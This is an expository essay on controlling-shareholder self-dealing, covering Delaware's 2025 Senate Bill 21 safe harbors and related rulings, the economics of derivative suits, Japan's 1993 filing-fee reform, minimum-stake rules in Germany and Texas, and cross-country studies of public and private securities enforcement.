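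Tesla's shareholders approved the plan again in June 2024, with about 76% of the votes cast, and also agreed to move the company's legal home to Texas. McCormick ruled that the new vote did not make the plan valid, but the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan in December 2025. According to the law firm Morris James, the court based its ruling on the standards for rescission, a remedy meant to return both sides to their earlier position. Rescission could not do that for Musk because he had already done six years of work. The court awarded one dollar in damages and did not decide whether McCormick was right that the plan was unfair.

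The case took more than seven years and shows the limits of reviewing a deal afterwards. In 2024, McCormick had to judge whether targets set in 2018 had been hard to reach, when Musk had already reached them. She also had no easy remedy, because Musk would get nothing for his work if she cancelled the plan, but upholding it would leave an unfair process almost unpunished.

### What Senate Bill 21 requires

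In March 2025, with Musk urging companies to leave, Delaware's legislature overrode much of this case law. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025), known as Senate Bill 21, creates safe harbors, which are sets of steps that protect a deal from legal challenge once the company has followed them. For an ordinary deal with a controller, one of these is enough:

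- A committee approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. It must have at least two members, all of whom the board considers disinterested, and they must know the material facts and have the power to negotiate and to say no.
- Disinterested shareholders approve the deal by a majority of the votes they cast, with accurate information and without coercion. The deal must be conditional on this vote by the time it goes to shareholders.

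A deal with neither approval survives if it is fair to the company and its shareholders. In a going-private deal, where the controller typically buys out the public shareholders, the company needs both approvals or must show that the deal is fair. Even for these deals, the law is looser than it was under *MFW*, because the controller no longer has to promise before bargaining begins that shareholders will get a vote.

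| Approvals obtained | After *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) | After *Match* (2024) | Ordinary deal since 2025 | Going-private deal since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fairness review | Fairness review | Fairness review | Fairness review |
| Committee only | Fairness review, burden on plaintiff | Fairness review, burden on plaintiff | Protected | Fairness review |
| Vote only | Fairness review, burden on plaintiff | Fairness review, burden on plaintiff | Protected | Fairness review |
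| Both | Fairness review, burden on plaintiff | Protected | Protected | Protected |

The act also narrows the definition of a controller. A shareholder is a controller if he has a majority of the votes or the right to choose directors who hold a majority of the board's votes. Otherwise he needs at least a third of the votes, managerial authority, and power equivalent to that of a majority owner. Musk, with 22% of the votes, would probably not have qualified.

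At a listed company, the law now presumes that a director is disinterested if the board finds that he is independent of both the company and the controller under the stock exchange's criteria. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Showing that the controller nominated or voted for the director is not enough.

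James could take advantage of these rules. Buyer's board could form a committee of the two directors he appointed, as long as they met the exchange's criteria. If they knew the facts, had the power to refuse, and approved the truck purchase in good faith and without gross negligence, no court could award damages merely because Buyer had overpaid. Under *Match*, their approval would only have shifted the burden of proof.

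Bebchuk and Hamdani's objection to independent directors applies to this committee, whose members still owe their seats to James. The act lets him choose between a committee and a vote, and he will presumably choose whichever is less likely to block the deal. Evidence from Israel and India suggests that votes restrain controllers, whereas independent directors in China almost never dissented. The comparison is imperfect because Delaware committees have stronger powers and face better courts than Chinese boards, but it gives reason to doubt that the two approvals are interchangeable.

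### Rutledge v. Clearway

The new law soon faced a constitutional challenge in a lawsuit over a wind farm purchase. In April 2024, Clearway Energy, Inc. bought an interest in an Idaho wind farm from its majority shareholder, Clearway Energy Group. Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock Joint Venture Targeted by Corporate Overhaul Challenge* (2025) puts the price at $117 million. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), shareholders did not vote on the purchase, but it was approved by a committee of directors whom the board considered independent under New York Stock Exchange rules.

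Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder, sued on May 6, 2025. He said Clearway had overpaid and that most of the directors who approved the deal also worked for the controller or its owners (Insurance Journal, 2026). Under the law at the time of the purchase, committee approval would only have shifted the burden of proof to him. But Senate Bill 21 also covered past deals unless someone had sued by February 17, 2025, and Rutledge sued 11 weeks after that date.

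Rutledge argued that SB 21 violated Delaware's constitution by taking away the Court of Chancery's traditional power to grant remedies and by destroying a claim he already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. The court reasoned, in passages quoted in Jenkins's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026), that the Court of Chancery could still hear Rutledge's claim, though under rules less favorable to him, and that his expectation that the old rules would continue was not property. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) notes that the court compared the act to an older law that lets companies free directors from paying damages for carelessness.

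The ruling sent the case back to the Court of Chancery to decide whether Clearway's committee met the new conditions. The court will consider whether the wind farm was overpriced only if the committee did not meet them.

### Judges and the new safe harbors

Since then, judges have had to decide how closely to examine the approvals. Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* that the court first applied the stronger presumption of independence in *Ayers v. Foley*, a dispute over pay, and dismissed the claims. The court also dismissed a suit challenging the student lender MPower's new borrowing, which would give two hedge funds control of the company. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* reports that a safe harbor protected the deal.

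*Dodiya v. Franklin*, decided in August 2026, reached the opposite result. It concerned the sale of Whole Earth Brands to an investment firm controlled by the chief executive's father. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) sets out the allegations, which the judge had to assume were true at that stage. The chief executive had sent his father's firm an internal analysis that valued the company at $9.73 a share, when the market price was $3.84. After the board discovered the leak, he refused to promise to stop. The board still gave him more confidential papers later, while telling shareholders that he had received nothing about the sale. Holders of 81% of the shares approved a price of $4.875 a share.

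The judge refused to apply either safe harbor at this stage, because the board might have been grossly negligent and the shareholders had apparently voted on false information. But she dismissed the claims against the five outside directors, whom the company's charter protected from damages for carelessness. She also accepted as disinterested a director who had earned more than $12 million working for the company's conflicted executive chairman, in a job that ended in 2014. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) suggests that some earlier cases might have come out differently on that point.

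A dispute at the internet company Cloudflare bears on what "good faith" means. Its founders wanted a new share structure that would let them keep control while owning as little as 2% of the company, according to lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). A committee approved the plan, but Vice Chancellor Travis Laster blocked it in autumn 2026. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that he saw a reasonable chance that the committee had acted to appease the founders.

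In *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) object that Laster had accepted that the directors were independent and not negligent. They write that earlier Delaware cases defined bad faith as knowing misconduct, and that Laster relied on weak signs such as the board's use of the messaging app Signal. They have a point about predictability, because a company cannot easily prove that its directors had the right state of mind. But the act lists good faith as a separate condition. If only deliberate wrongdoing counts as bad faith, shareholders will have little protection against independent directors who are eager to please a controller. Laster has cleared the way for an immediate appeal, so the Delaware Supreme Court may soon have to decide what counts as bad faith. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports a January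 hearing in a similar dispute over nonvoting shares at Meta.

### The case for and against the 2025 law

Supporters say the old rules made fair deals too risky. Jones Day's *Delaware Restores Balance and Provides Greater Certainty for Fiduciaries and Stockholders Alike* (2025) argues that the act gives directors and shareholders predictable rules and rightly trusts people without a conflict to decide. Assaf Hamdani and Goshen, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, make a more general case for considering the controller's interests. In their view, founders keep control mainly to pursue a business idea that other investors may not yet understand, and everyone gains if it succeeds. The law should therefore balance the minority's protection against the founder's freedom to carry out the idea. This argument supports a founder's control over strategy more than it supports his freedom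 to sell trucks to his own company.

Companies can also avoid a strict court by reincorporating in another state, which leaves their shareholders without that court's protection. In February 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the business judgment rule covered Tripadvisor's decision to reincorporate in Nevada, where insiders face less risk of liability.

Critics reply that the act removed a safeguard to solve a problem that barely existed. Rudy (2025), in *Delaware Legislature Guts Legal Protections For Public Stockholders of Controlled Corporations*, calls the problem "made-up" and notes that institutional investors, unions and academics broadly opposed the bill. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Jones Day advises companies and Rudy sues them on behalf of shareholders.

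Share prices are a less partisan test. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the share performance of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with that of the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere, around the first trading day after the bill became public. The Delaware companies did 1.4% worse, a loss of about $700 billion. Those with two classes of shares did 2.3% worse than those with one. Each extra 10 percentage points of votes held by the largest holder was associated with a further fall of 0.25%. The *Match* ruling had moved prices little, which suggests that investors had not thought the double approval too costly.

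*Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study by two economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates. They compared the stock returns of Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with those of the other companies in the index, from the bill's introduction to its signing. Returns did not differ between the two groups, or between Delaware companies with one class of shares and those with two. But the economists acknowledge that they did not adjust for company size or industry, and over more than five weeks other news can easily hide a loss of 1% or 2%.

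Khoo and Tallarita's study is stronger on method, and its pattern across companies is more convincing than its average. The average fall of 1.4% seems large given that many Delaware companies have no controller, and other news may have hurt Delaware companies in the same few days. But such news would not easily explain why companies were hurt more when their largest shareholder had more votes. The results show what investors expected, not how much controllers have since taken.

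Figures from the court and the state are less informative. Coinbase and Dropbox have left Delaware, but the governor's office counted 2.2 million companies and other entities there in 2025, up from 2.1 million. Krebs (2026) reports in *Del. Chancery Court Saw Record Number Of Filings In 2025* that the Court of Chancery received more cases in 2025 than ever before. That total covers every kind of case, so it doesn't show whether shareholders now bring fewer suits over controllers' deals.

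## Shareholder lawsuits and their cost: Japan's 1993 reform

A judge can rule on the truck purchase only if someone brings a case. The claim belongs to Buyer, because Buyer overpaid, but James controls Buyer and will not let it sue him. Another shareholder can sue on Buyer's behalf in a derivative suit, but the damages go to Buyer, so every shareholder benefits in proportion to his shares, including those who did nothing.

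A shareholder who sues does the work for all the others. Takahashi, in *Shareholder derivative action*, calls the small personal reward an obvious disincentive to suing, because a successful plaintiff gains only through higher dividends or a higher share price.

### What a 1% holder can gain

Suppose an investor owns 1% of Buyer. Suing to recover the $100 would cost her $5, and she has a 40% chance of winning. On average the suit would bring Buyer $40, but her share of that is 40 cents, so she would lose $4.60 by suing. She comes out ahead only if

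a × q × R > C

where a is her stake, q her chance of winning, R the amount Buyer would recover and C her cost. With these numbers she would need more than 12.5% of Buyer. An investor with 20% would gain $8 on average and pay $5, so she could afford to sue. But she would gain the whole $8 if another shareholder sued first, so each large holder may wait for the others.

The law can change this calculation by lowering the filing fee or by having someone else pay the lawyers. In the United States, a lawyer commonly takes such a case without charge and collects a share of the recovery if it succeeds. If the share is a quarter, the lawyer can expect $10 from the suit over the trucks, twice what the suit costs.

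The lawyer then makes the decisions, but has different interests from Buyer. Suppose James offers to settle for $30 when the lawyer has spent only $1. The lawyer would get $7.50 from the settlement. A trial would bring the lawyer $10 on average but cost another $4, leaving $6. The lawyer therefore prefers to settle, even though Buyer would get $22.50 from the settlement and an average of $30 from a trial. A weak suit can also be profitable if the defendants would rather pay than fight.

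Better access to evidence raises q, the plaintiff's chance of winning. The documents that show what James knew about the trucks are in the files of a company he controls. If the plaintiff cannot get them and q falls from 40% to 10%, the lawyer's expected fee drops to $2.50 and no longer covers the cost. Unlike the other rules, a minimum stake excludes small shareholders without making a suit more attractive to large ones.

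### Japan cuts the filing fee

Japan adopted the derivative suit in 1950, during the Allied occupation, and modelled it on an Illinois statute. Shareholders rarely used it. Fujita (2005), in *Transformation of the Management Liability Regime in Japan*, cites an estimate of about 20 suits between 1950 and 1990. Fujita attributes the low number to the filing fee, though some scholars attribute it to a Japanese dislike of litigation.

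Courts set the fee according to the sum claimed for the company. A shareholder who alleged a large loss had to pay a large fee in advance, however few shares she owned, and she got it back only if she won. Suppose the fee is a fraction f of the claim and she has no other costs. If she wins, she gains a × R, and if she loses, she is out f × R. The size of the loss cancels out, and suing pays only if

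a > f × (1 − q) / q

If the fee is 0.5% of the claim and her chance of winning is 10%, she needs more than 4.5% of the company, whether the insider took a million yen or a billion. With a flat fee F, the condition becomes

a > (F / R) × (1 − q) / q

and the stake she needs shrinks as the loss grows. For a claim of 10 billion yen and a fee of 8,200 yen, it is less than a thousandth of one percent.

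In 1993, Japan lowered the fee for filing a derivative suit to a flat 8,200 yen, or about £40. The Tokyo High Court ruled that such a suit was not a property claim for the purpose of setting the fee, and Parliament wrote the same rule into the Commercial Code that year. Takahashi connects the reform to the scandals that emerged when Japan's bubble economy collapsed. Companies put up little resistance, and one of their representatives later recalled that they regretted accepting the lower fee without demanding limits on directors' liability in return. The fee is still flat, at 13,000 yen, according to Monolith Law Office's *Legal Framework and Key Case Law Pertaining to Shareholder Derivative Actions*. Zhao (2020), by contrast, describes complications over the litigation fee in China since the derivative suit was introduced there.

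Fujita obtained yearly counts of pending suits from Shoji-Homu, a legal publisher.

| End of year | District courts | High courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| 1995 | 148 | 14 | 162 |
| 1997 | 172 | 15 | 187 |
| 1999 | 202 | 18 | 220 |
| 2001 | 166 | 23 | 189 |
| 2003 | 150 | Not available | Not available |
| 2005 | 102 | Not available | Not available |

These are pending cases, so the total rises when courts take longer as well as when more people sue. For example, 220 pending suits correspond to about 110 new ones a year if cases last two years on average, but only 55 if they last four. The 1993 figure is also a poor measure of litigation under the old fee, because it dates from the end of the reform year. Still, 86 pending suits is far more than the few filed in earlier years could have produced, and the number more than doubled in the next six years. It then fell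 by half in the district courts, although the fee stayed low.

### Who sues when suing doesn't pay

The flat fee removed one cost, but a plaintiff still has to pay a lawyer and benefits from only a small fraction of any recovery. West (2001), in *Why Shareholders Sue*, studied who gained from the new suits. Most plaintiffs lost. Few suits settled, the settlements were small, and shareholders got no direct benefit through the share price. West concludes that lawyers' incentives explain most of the suits, as in the United States, and attributes the rest to non-monetary motives, corporate troublemakers, insurance and "piggyback" enforcement, in which a private suit follows action by the authorities.

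Nakahigashi and Puchniak agree that shareholders made no money but find that lawyers didn't either. They report that the rise in suits began several years before 1993, so the lower fee cannot explain all of it. They argue that even after the reform, the costs and benefits of suing in Japan resembled those in most other countries, where shareholders seldom bring derivative suits. For example, plaintiffs had weak rights to obtain evidence before trial and no American-style system for paying lawyers out of the recovery.

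Another explanation, from Puchniak's *Japan's love for derivative actions*, is that many plaintiffs wanted something other than damages. Puchniak identifies social activists as the largest single force behind the suits. The most important activist group was the Kabunushi Ombudsman, or shareholders' ombudsman, which sued to advance its political agenda. Other plaintiffs were *sokaiya*, racketeers who extort money from companies. Even a losing suit could make their next threat more credible. Puchniak attributes many of the remaining suits to mistakes, such as overconfidence and copying other plaintiffs.

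The timing is good evidence that the flat fee did not cause the whole rise in lawsuits. The fee could still have had a large effect, because the scandals of the early 1990s could have started the rise and the fee could have sustained it. The theory of irrational plaintiffs is harder to test, because it covers the suits that the other explanations don't account for, and some of those plaintiffs may have had motives that researchers could not observe.

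The dispute over lawyers depends partly on what counts as a gain. Takahashi describes an attorney who sued as a plaintiff to become famous and charge higher fees. In 1989 the Tokyo High Court refused to dismiss the suit as an abuse and ruled in his favor. A lawyer like this could lose money on the case and make it back from later clients.

The motive for suing matters to Buyer's other shareholders because it determines which cases reach a court. Activists have challenged spending on nuclear power plants and golf courses, but they have much less reason to care about an inflated price for used trucks, even if it costs shareholders more than a golf course would.

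### Bonds for doubtful suits

Japan does not require shareholders to hold a minimum stake to sue on the company's behalf. A plaintiff needs only to have owned a share for six months, asked the company to sue, and waited 60 days. She can even buy the share after learning of the misconduct. Judges soon began to rely instead on ordering plaintiffs to post a bond, which secures the directors' own claim for damages if the suit proves wrongful.

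A director can get an order requiring the plaintiff to post a bond by making an initial showing that she sued in bad faith. This usually means that she will probably lose and knows it, though some judges have also found bad faith where she should have known. Fujita reports that directors almost always ask for a bond and often get one. Takahashi adds that judges have often set the sum so high that the plaintiff had to give up. Bonds therefore brought back part of the cost that parliament removed in 1993, but judges could impose it on the weak cases. Judges disagreed about political motives. Some treated a campaign against a nuclear plant as a wrongful purpose, but an appeal court in Nagoya overturned one such ruling.

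Share prices rose when judges ordered plaintiffs to post a bond, according to research that Fujita cites. Investors apparently expected those suits to cost the company more than they would recover for it. A bond cannot stop a suit that would hurt the company but that the plaintiff may well win, so in 2005 the government proposed letting judges dismiss such suits. Parliament dropped the proposal to preserve shareholders' check on management.

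However, share prices are a poor guide to the value of the whole system. Suppose each suit recovers $4 on average and costs the company $6 in fees and lost time, so ten suits lose $20. If those suits deter one controller from a deal that would have cost his minority shareholders $40, investors as a group are $20 better off, but the gain goes to shareholders of a company that nobody sued.

In a study that Fujita reviews, Hirose and Yanagawa looked for signs of this deterrent effect by measuring how shares in the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, responded to the 1993 reform. Companies whose directors were soon sued did worse than the others, and companies whose directors later lost in court did worse than those whose directors won. Investors seem to have expected suits to fall mostly on directors who had done something wrong, which is a condition for deterrence. But most of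 the conduct at issue probably predated the reform, so the price changes don't show whether directors behaved better afterwards. The fall in prices also suggests that investors expected the suits to cost these companies more than they would bring in.

### Few famous cases about self-dealing

Fujita's counts do not separate self-dealing from other breaches of duty, so they don't show how often shareholders sued over deals like James's. The best-known suits were not about self-dealing. *Greenmail, Japanese Style* describes a suit that reached the Supreme Court in 2006, against five directors of the sewing-machine maker Janome over their dealings with an extortionist. The largest judgments, against directors of Daiwa Bank and the power company Tepco, were over poor supervision and poor safety.

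One reason may be that many large Japanese companies were not run by a founder like James. *Reconsidering the Importance of Law in Japanese Corporate Governance* (Aronson 2003) describes and questions a model in which career managers filled the boards and the company's main bank watched over them. Such managers can still enrich themselves, but it is harder for them than for a founder to pass money to another company they own.

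Under the old Commercial Code, self-dealing suits were much easier to win than challenges to ordinary business decisions. A director whose deal with the company caused it a loss was liable even if he had not been careless and the board had approved the deal. The directors who approved it were also liable, unless they had objected at the time. A plaintiff in James's case would therefore have had to prove a loss but not a flawed process.

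A trader at Daiwa Bank's New York branch lost $1.1 billion through unauthorized deals, which came to light in 1995. In September 2000 the Osaka District Court ordered eleven current and former directors to pay the bank a total of $775 million. Some had failed to set up controls that could have prevented or exposed the trading. The court also found directors liable for concealing the losses and failing to report the crime to the American authorities in time. The case later settled for 250 million yen, about 0.3% of the roughly 80 billion yen judgment.

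Aronson nevertheless considers Daiwa the most important derivative suit in Japan, and perhaps the only one to establish a rule of general value. Companies changed their practices, and directors rushed to buy liability insurance. This is a reasonable objection to judging derivative suits by the average one, since a single ruling on what directors must do can affect thousands of companies.

The judgment also prompted a 2001 law that let shareholders vote by a large majority to limit a director's liability, or authorize the board to do so. The limit was six years' pay for a representative director, who has authority to represent the company, two for an outside director and four for any other director. A representative director earning 50 million yen a year would owe at most 300 million. Liability for gross negligence or self-dealing could not be limited. A 2005 reform made the limit available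 to some directors involved in self-dealing, but not to one who had dealt with the company for his own benefit. James would therefore have remained liable for the full loss unless every shareholder agreed to release him.

### The Tepco judgments

Forty-eight shareholders sued over the 2011 meltdown at Tepco's Fukushima nuclear plant (Fortune, 2022). In July 2022 a Tokyo judge ordered four former heads of the company to pay it 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion) for failing to prepare for a tsunami. A filing fee of 0.5% of that sum would have been almost 67 billion yen. AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) describes the award as probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil case.

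The Tokyo High Court overturned the Fukushima compensation ruling on June 6, 2025. A government assessment in 2002 had identified the risk of a very large tsunami, but the judges found that the executives could not have foreseen the one that struck, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two of the four executives in a criminal case. The shareholders planned to appeal the civil ruling to the Supreme Court.

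No executive could pay even a hundredth of 13 trillion yen, so most of the award could neither compensate Tepco nor deter executives further. The size of the potential damages may even have made a finding of liability less likely. Fujita points out that Japanese judges have little discretion to reduce damages once they hold a director liable. Before the 2001 limits, they had to ask whether he had behaved badly enough to deserve bankruptcy. This problem arises less often in self-dealing cases, because the insider has usually received much of what the company lost and can return it.

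### Minimum stakes in Germany and Texas

Germany introduced a derivative suit in 2005 with much stricter conditions than Japan's (Eisen, *Limitations on Derivative Actions in Germany and Japan to Prevent Abuse*). German plaintiffs must together own either 1% of the company or shares with a total par value of €100,000. Par value is the nominal amount printed on a share, so if shares with a par value of €1 trade at €50, plaintiffs need €5 million worth of shares to meet the second threshold. They must have bought their shares before news of the misconduct came out. They must also persuade a judge at a preliminary hearing that there are signs of dishonesty or a serious breach of law.

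If the German judge lets a case proceed after that hearing, the company covers the plaintiffs' costs even if they lose, unless they got that far by pleading false facts. Eisen puts their financial risk in the preliminary stage at about €12,000. If insiders have taken €10 million, a full recovery is worth €100,000 to a 1% holder, so the expense alone should not deter her from bringing a strong case. Yet Eisen found only one attempt to use the procedure by 2012. Low costs evidently do little to encourage lawsuits when few people may sue and nobody, including the lawyers, earns much from suing. The German figures don't show how much of this is due to the minimum stake and how much to the other conditions.

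Texas also lets listed companies restrict who can bring a derivative suit. Under Senate Bill 29, enacted in May 2025, they can set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the shares. Tesla, which had moved to Texas after the ruling on Musk's pay, adopted the full 3% within days. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of shares, whereas the investor who challenged Musk's pay in Delaware owned nine shares.

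A threshold keeps out people with nothing at stake, whose lawyers may be suing only for a settlement, but it also removes the plaintiffs through whom lawyers bring good cases. The shareholders who can still sue have little more reason to do so. In the suit over the trucks, a 3% holder would gain $1.20 on average and pay $5. At the largest companies, the few outside investors with 3% are mostly fund managers, and a fund that sued would bear the cost while competing funds shared the recovery. A company's board can adopt the threshold in its bylaws, as Tesla's did, and James and his two appointees, who hold three of the five seats on Buyer's board, could do the same.

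## Private lawsuits against public regulators

If no shareholder can afford to sue James, a public regulator may still act. In the United States, that regulator is chiefly the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. Federal prosecutors can add criminal charges. A regulator doesn't need a 3% stake or a share of the recovery, because taxpayers or the financial industry pay for its work. Economists and lawyers have argued for twenty years about whether regulators do more for investors than private lawsuits. Much of the dispute is about how to measure a regulator's strength.

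### Evidence, penalties and motives

Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, argue that neither private lawsuits nor public regulators are obviously better in principle. Shareholders have their own money at stake and may know the company well, but each hopes that another will pay for the suit. A regulator's staff can bring a case even when each shareholder's loss is small, but they gain nothing when Buyer gets its $100 back, and they may know little about the price of trucks.

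Regulators can often get evidence more easily than private plaintiffs. Many can order people to hand over documents and testify before any lawsuit begins. The SEC also pays for tips. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the year to September 2026. A regulator can also watch the whole market for signs of insider trading, which no single shareholder could afford to do.

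The penalties differ too. A derivative suit usually recovers only what the company lost, which is too little to deter an insider who may escape liability. A regulator can add a fine or revoke a license, and a prosecutor can seek a prison sentence.

Jackson and Roe also doubt that private suits in the United States make the right people pay. When investors sue over misleading statements, the company often pays, so the cost falls on shareholders who did nothing wrong. This objection applies less to a derivative suit over the trucks, because James would have to pay Buyer.

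Regulators are more exposed to politics than private plaintiffs are. Congress cut the SEC's funding in the 1990s, when the stock market was doing well, and raised it after the Enron scandal. In some countries, officials use their powers to collect bribes or punish political opponents. Some analysts therefore prefer private suits in those countries, but Jackson and Roe see little reason to expect the courts there to be more honest. They add that a specialized agency may be easier to reform than a whole judiciary.

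Each enforcer can also catch insiders the other misses. If private plaintiffs and the regulator each have an independent 10% chance of catching James, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. With $30 to gain from the trucks, a penalty above $128 would then deter him. If both chances fall by half, the combined chance is 9.75% and the penalty has to exceed $278. In practice the chances are linked, because an SEC case makes private suits over the same conduct substantially more likely.

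### Securities law in 49 countries

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, compared private and public enforcement in 49 countries with large stock markets. They asked a lawyer in each country about the law of December 2000 on selling new shares to the public, when a company's owner has good reason to hide bad news. They turned the answers into three scores from 0 to 1:

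- Disclosure is the average of six items. One is whether investors must receive a prospectus, the document that describes the company and its shares. The others cover insiders' pay, large shareholdings, insiders' own shares, unusual contracts and deals with related parties.
- Liability measures how little an investor has to prove to recover losses from a misleading prospectus. A country scores 1 if she needs to show only that the prospectus was misleading, and 2/3 if she must also show that she relied on it or that it caused her loss. It scores 1/3 if she must prove negligence as well, and 0 if she must prove intent or gross negligence or cannot recover at all. The score averages the rules for the company and its directors, the firm that helps sell the shares, and the accountants.
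- Public enforcement is the average of five scores. They cover the regulator's independence and focus, its powers to make rules, investigate and give orders, and the criminal penalties for a misleading prospectus.

| Country | Disclosure | Liability | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Peru | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| France | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| United Kingdom | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
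| Ecuador | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Germany | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Japan | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

La Porta and his co-authors then estimated how markets varied with each score, controlling for income per head, court efficiency and the older anti-director rights index. The table shows the change associated with a two-standard-deviation rise in each score. For disclosure, that is roughly the increase from the Netherlands' score to that of the United States.

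| Outcome | Disclosure | Liability | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market value outside the largest owners' hands, relative to GDP | 27 points higher | 23 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Listed companies per person | 52% more | 28% more | No clear change |
| Block premium | 13 points lower | 6.6 points lower | No clear change |
| Share of large companies held by their top three owners | 9 points lower | No clear change | No clear change |

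The links between public enforcement and market value, and between liability and the block premium, were only weakly significant. When the three economists put all three scores into the same regressions, disclosure predicted all seven outcomes, liability predicted three, and public enforcement predicted none. They concluded that securities law helps markets mainly by making private contracts and lawsuits work better, and that poor countries should not expect a regulator to get a stock market started. In the richer half of the sample, the only part of public enforcement associated with larger markets was the regulator's power to make rules.

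This is better evidence for disclosure than for lawsuits. The liability score measures what a plaintiff has to prove, not whether anyone sues. La Porta and colleagues also checked whether a country allowed class actions or let lawyers take their fee from the recovery, and neither made a significant difference to its markets. Yet experience in Japan and Germany suggests that such practical matters largely decide whether shareholders sue.

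### Fines and prison terms on paper

Djankov and colleagues also found no benefit from public enforcement when they studied James's truck deal. They scored each country on whether the law could fine or imprison James, and whether it could fine or imprison the people who approved the purchase, even though everyone had followed the procedure. Belgium could prosecute the directors who approved the deal, but not James. Sweden could prosecute James if he had meant to harm Buyer.

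The researchers separately recorded the prison term James faced for hiding his conflict, which averaged 4.6 years. Neither this term nor the score for penalties on a properly approved deal was associated with larger stock markets, more listed companies or less concentrated ownership. The score did not predict larger markets in either rich or poor countries. The only significant result was that countries with tougher penalties for an approved deal had higher block premiums, the opposite of the expected relationship.

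A long sentence deters James only if he thinks someone might impose it, and a country may have chosen long sentences because its officials catch so few people. The scores leave out actual prosecutions, so the result is weak evidence of what a determined prosecutor could achieve. It does suggest that statutory penalties alone do not reassure investors.

### Counting staff and budgets

Jackson and Roe found a further reason to distrust such scores. The two measures of public enforcement, one from the prospectus study and one from the truck deal, had a correlation of −0.11, so a country that looked strict on one was no more likely to look strict on the other. Jackson and Roe measured what governments spent on securities regulators instead of the powers those regulators had. They divided each regulator's staff by the country's population and its budget by GDP. Their main sample had staff figures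 for 38 countries and budgets for 34.

The new measures considerably changed some countries' rankings. France had scored well above average for its regulator's formal powers, but the regulator's budget was $28,900 per $1 billion of GDP, about a third of the average. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulators per million people, and Spain had just over eight.

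Jackson and Roe first repeated the 2006 regressions on four measures of market size: total value, trading, the number of listed companies and initial public offerings. Staff or budget was significant in 14 of 16 estimates, and formal powers in 3 of 12. They then used newer market data and added the scores for disclosure and liability. Staffing was significant in 19 of 20 estimates and budgets in all of them. Disclosure often remained significant, but liability rarely did, and in some estimates stricter liability was associated with smaller markets.

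The estimated effect of a larger budget was enormous. Each extra $1,000 of budget per $1 billion of GDP went with a stock market larger by 0.73 points of GDP. For a rise of one standard deviation, or $108,600, this gives

108.6 × 0.73 ≈ 79 points of GDP

The average market was worth about 80% of GDP, so it would nearly double. A similar rise in the disclosure score would add less than a fifth.

An ordinary country should not expect such a gain, because one standard deviation is more than the average regulator's entire budget. It is that large because financial centers such as Hong Kong and Luxembourg spend far more than other places. Nigeria's reported budget was four times that of the United States relative to GDP, which could reflect a misplaced decimal point or paying employees who do no work. When Jackson and Roe used a method that gives unusual countries less weight, staffing was statistically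 significant in only 8 of 20 estimates and budgets in 11. When they left out Nigeria and Hong Kong, resources and disclosure predicted market size about equally well. The evidence therefore supports a link between well-funded regulators and large markets, but does not establish how strong that link is.

The change of measure matters because a parliament can copy a foreign statute without hiring anyone to enforce it. A score for formal powers groups such a country with those that have active regulators, which blurs any effect of enforcement. It can also exaggerate the effect of lawsuits. Countries with well-funded regulators tend to score higher on liability, so a regression that omits the regulator's budget may attribute the regulator's effect to lawsuits. La Porta and colleagues had tried counting regulators' employees and found no effect, but they don't mention dividing by population, and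 a raw count can make a country look strict merely because it is large.

Regulators with similar staff and budgets can use them differently. The Americans imposed more formal penalties than the British, who relied more on supervision and informal pressure, though the two countries' regulators had similar resources. Jackson and Roe's figures cannot show which approach works better.

### Do budgets follow markets?

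A large stock market may also cause a large regulatory budget. One reader of Jackson and Roe's paper compared securities regulators to the clerks who register cars. When more drivers pay fees, the office hires more clerks, but hiring clerks doesn't put more cars on the road. Jackson and Roe reply that politicians usually set a regulator's budget, and that people might well drive less if nobody issued license plates or checked insurance. They expect market size and regulatory budgets to affect each other. The SEC's history doesn't fit the comparison with clerks, since Congress cut the agency's funding in good years and raised it after scandals. But a few years in one country can't explain why Luxembourg spends so much more than Spain.

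They also used instrumental variables to try to isolate the effect of enforcement. With legal origin as the instrument, the results were not significant for either kind of enforcement. With the size of the economy as the instrument, the results for regulators' resources were significant in six of eight estimates, but a large economy may need a large stock market for other reasons.

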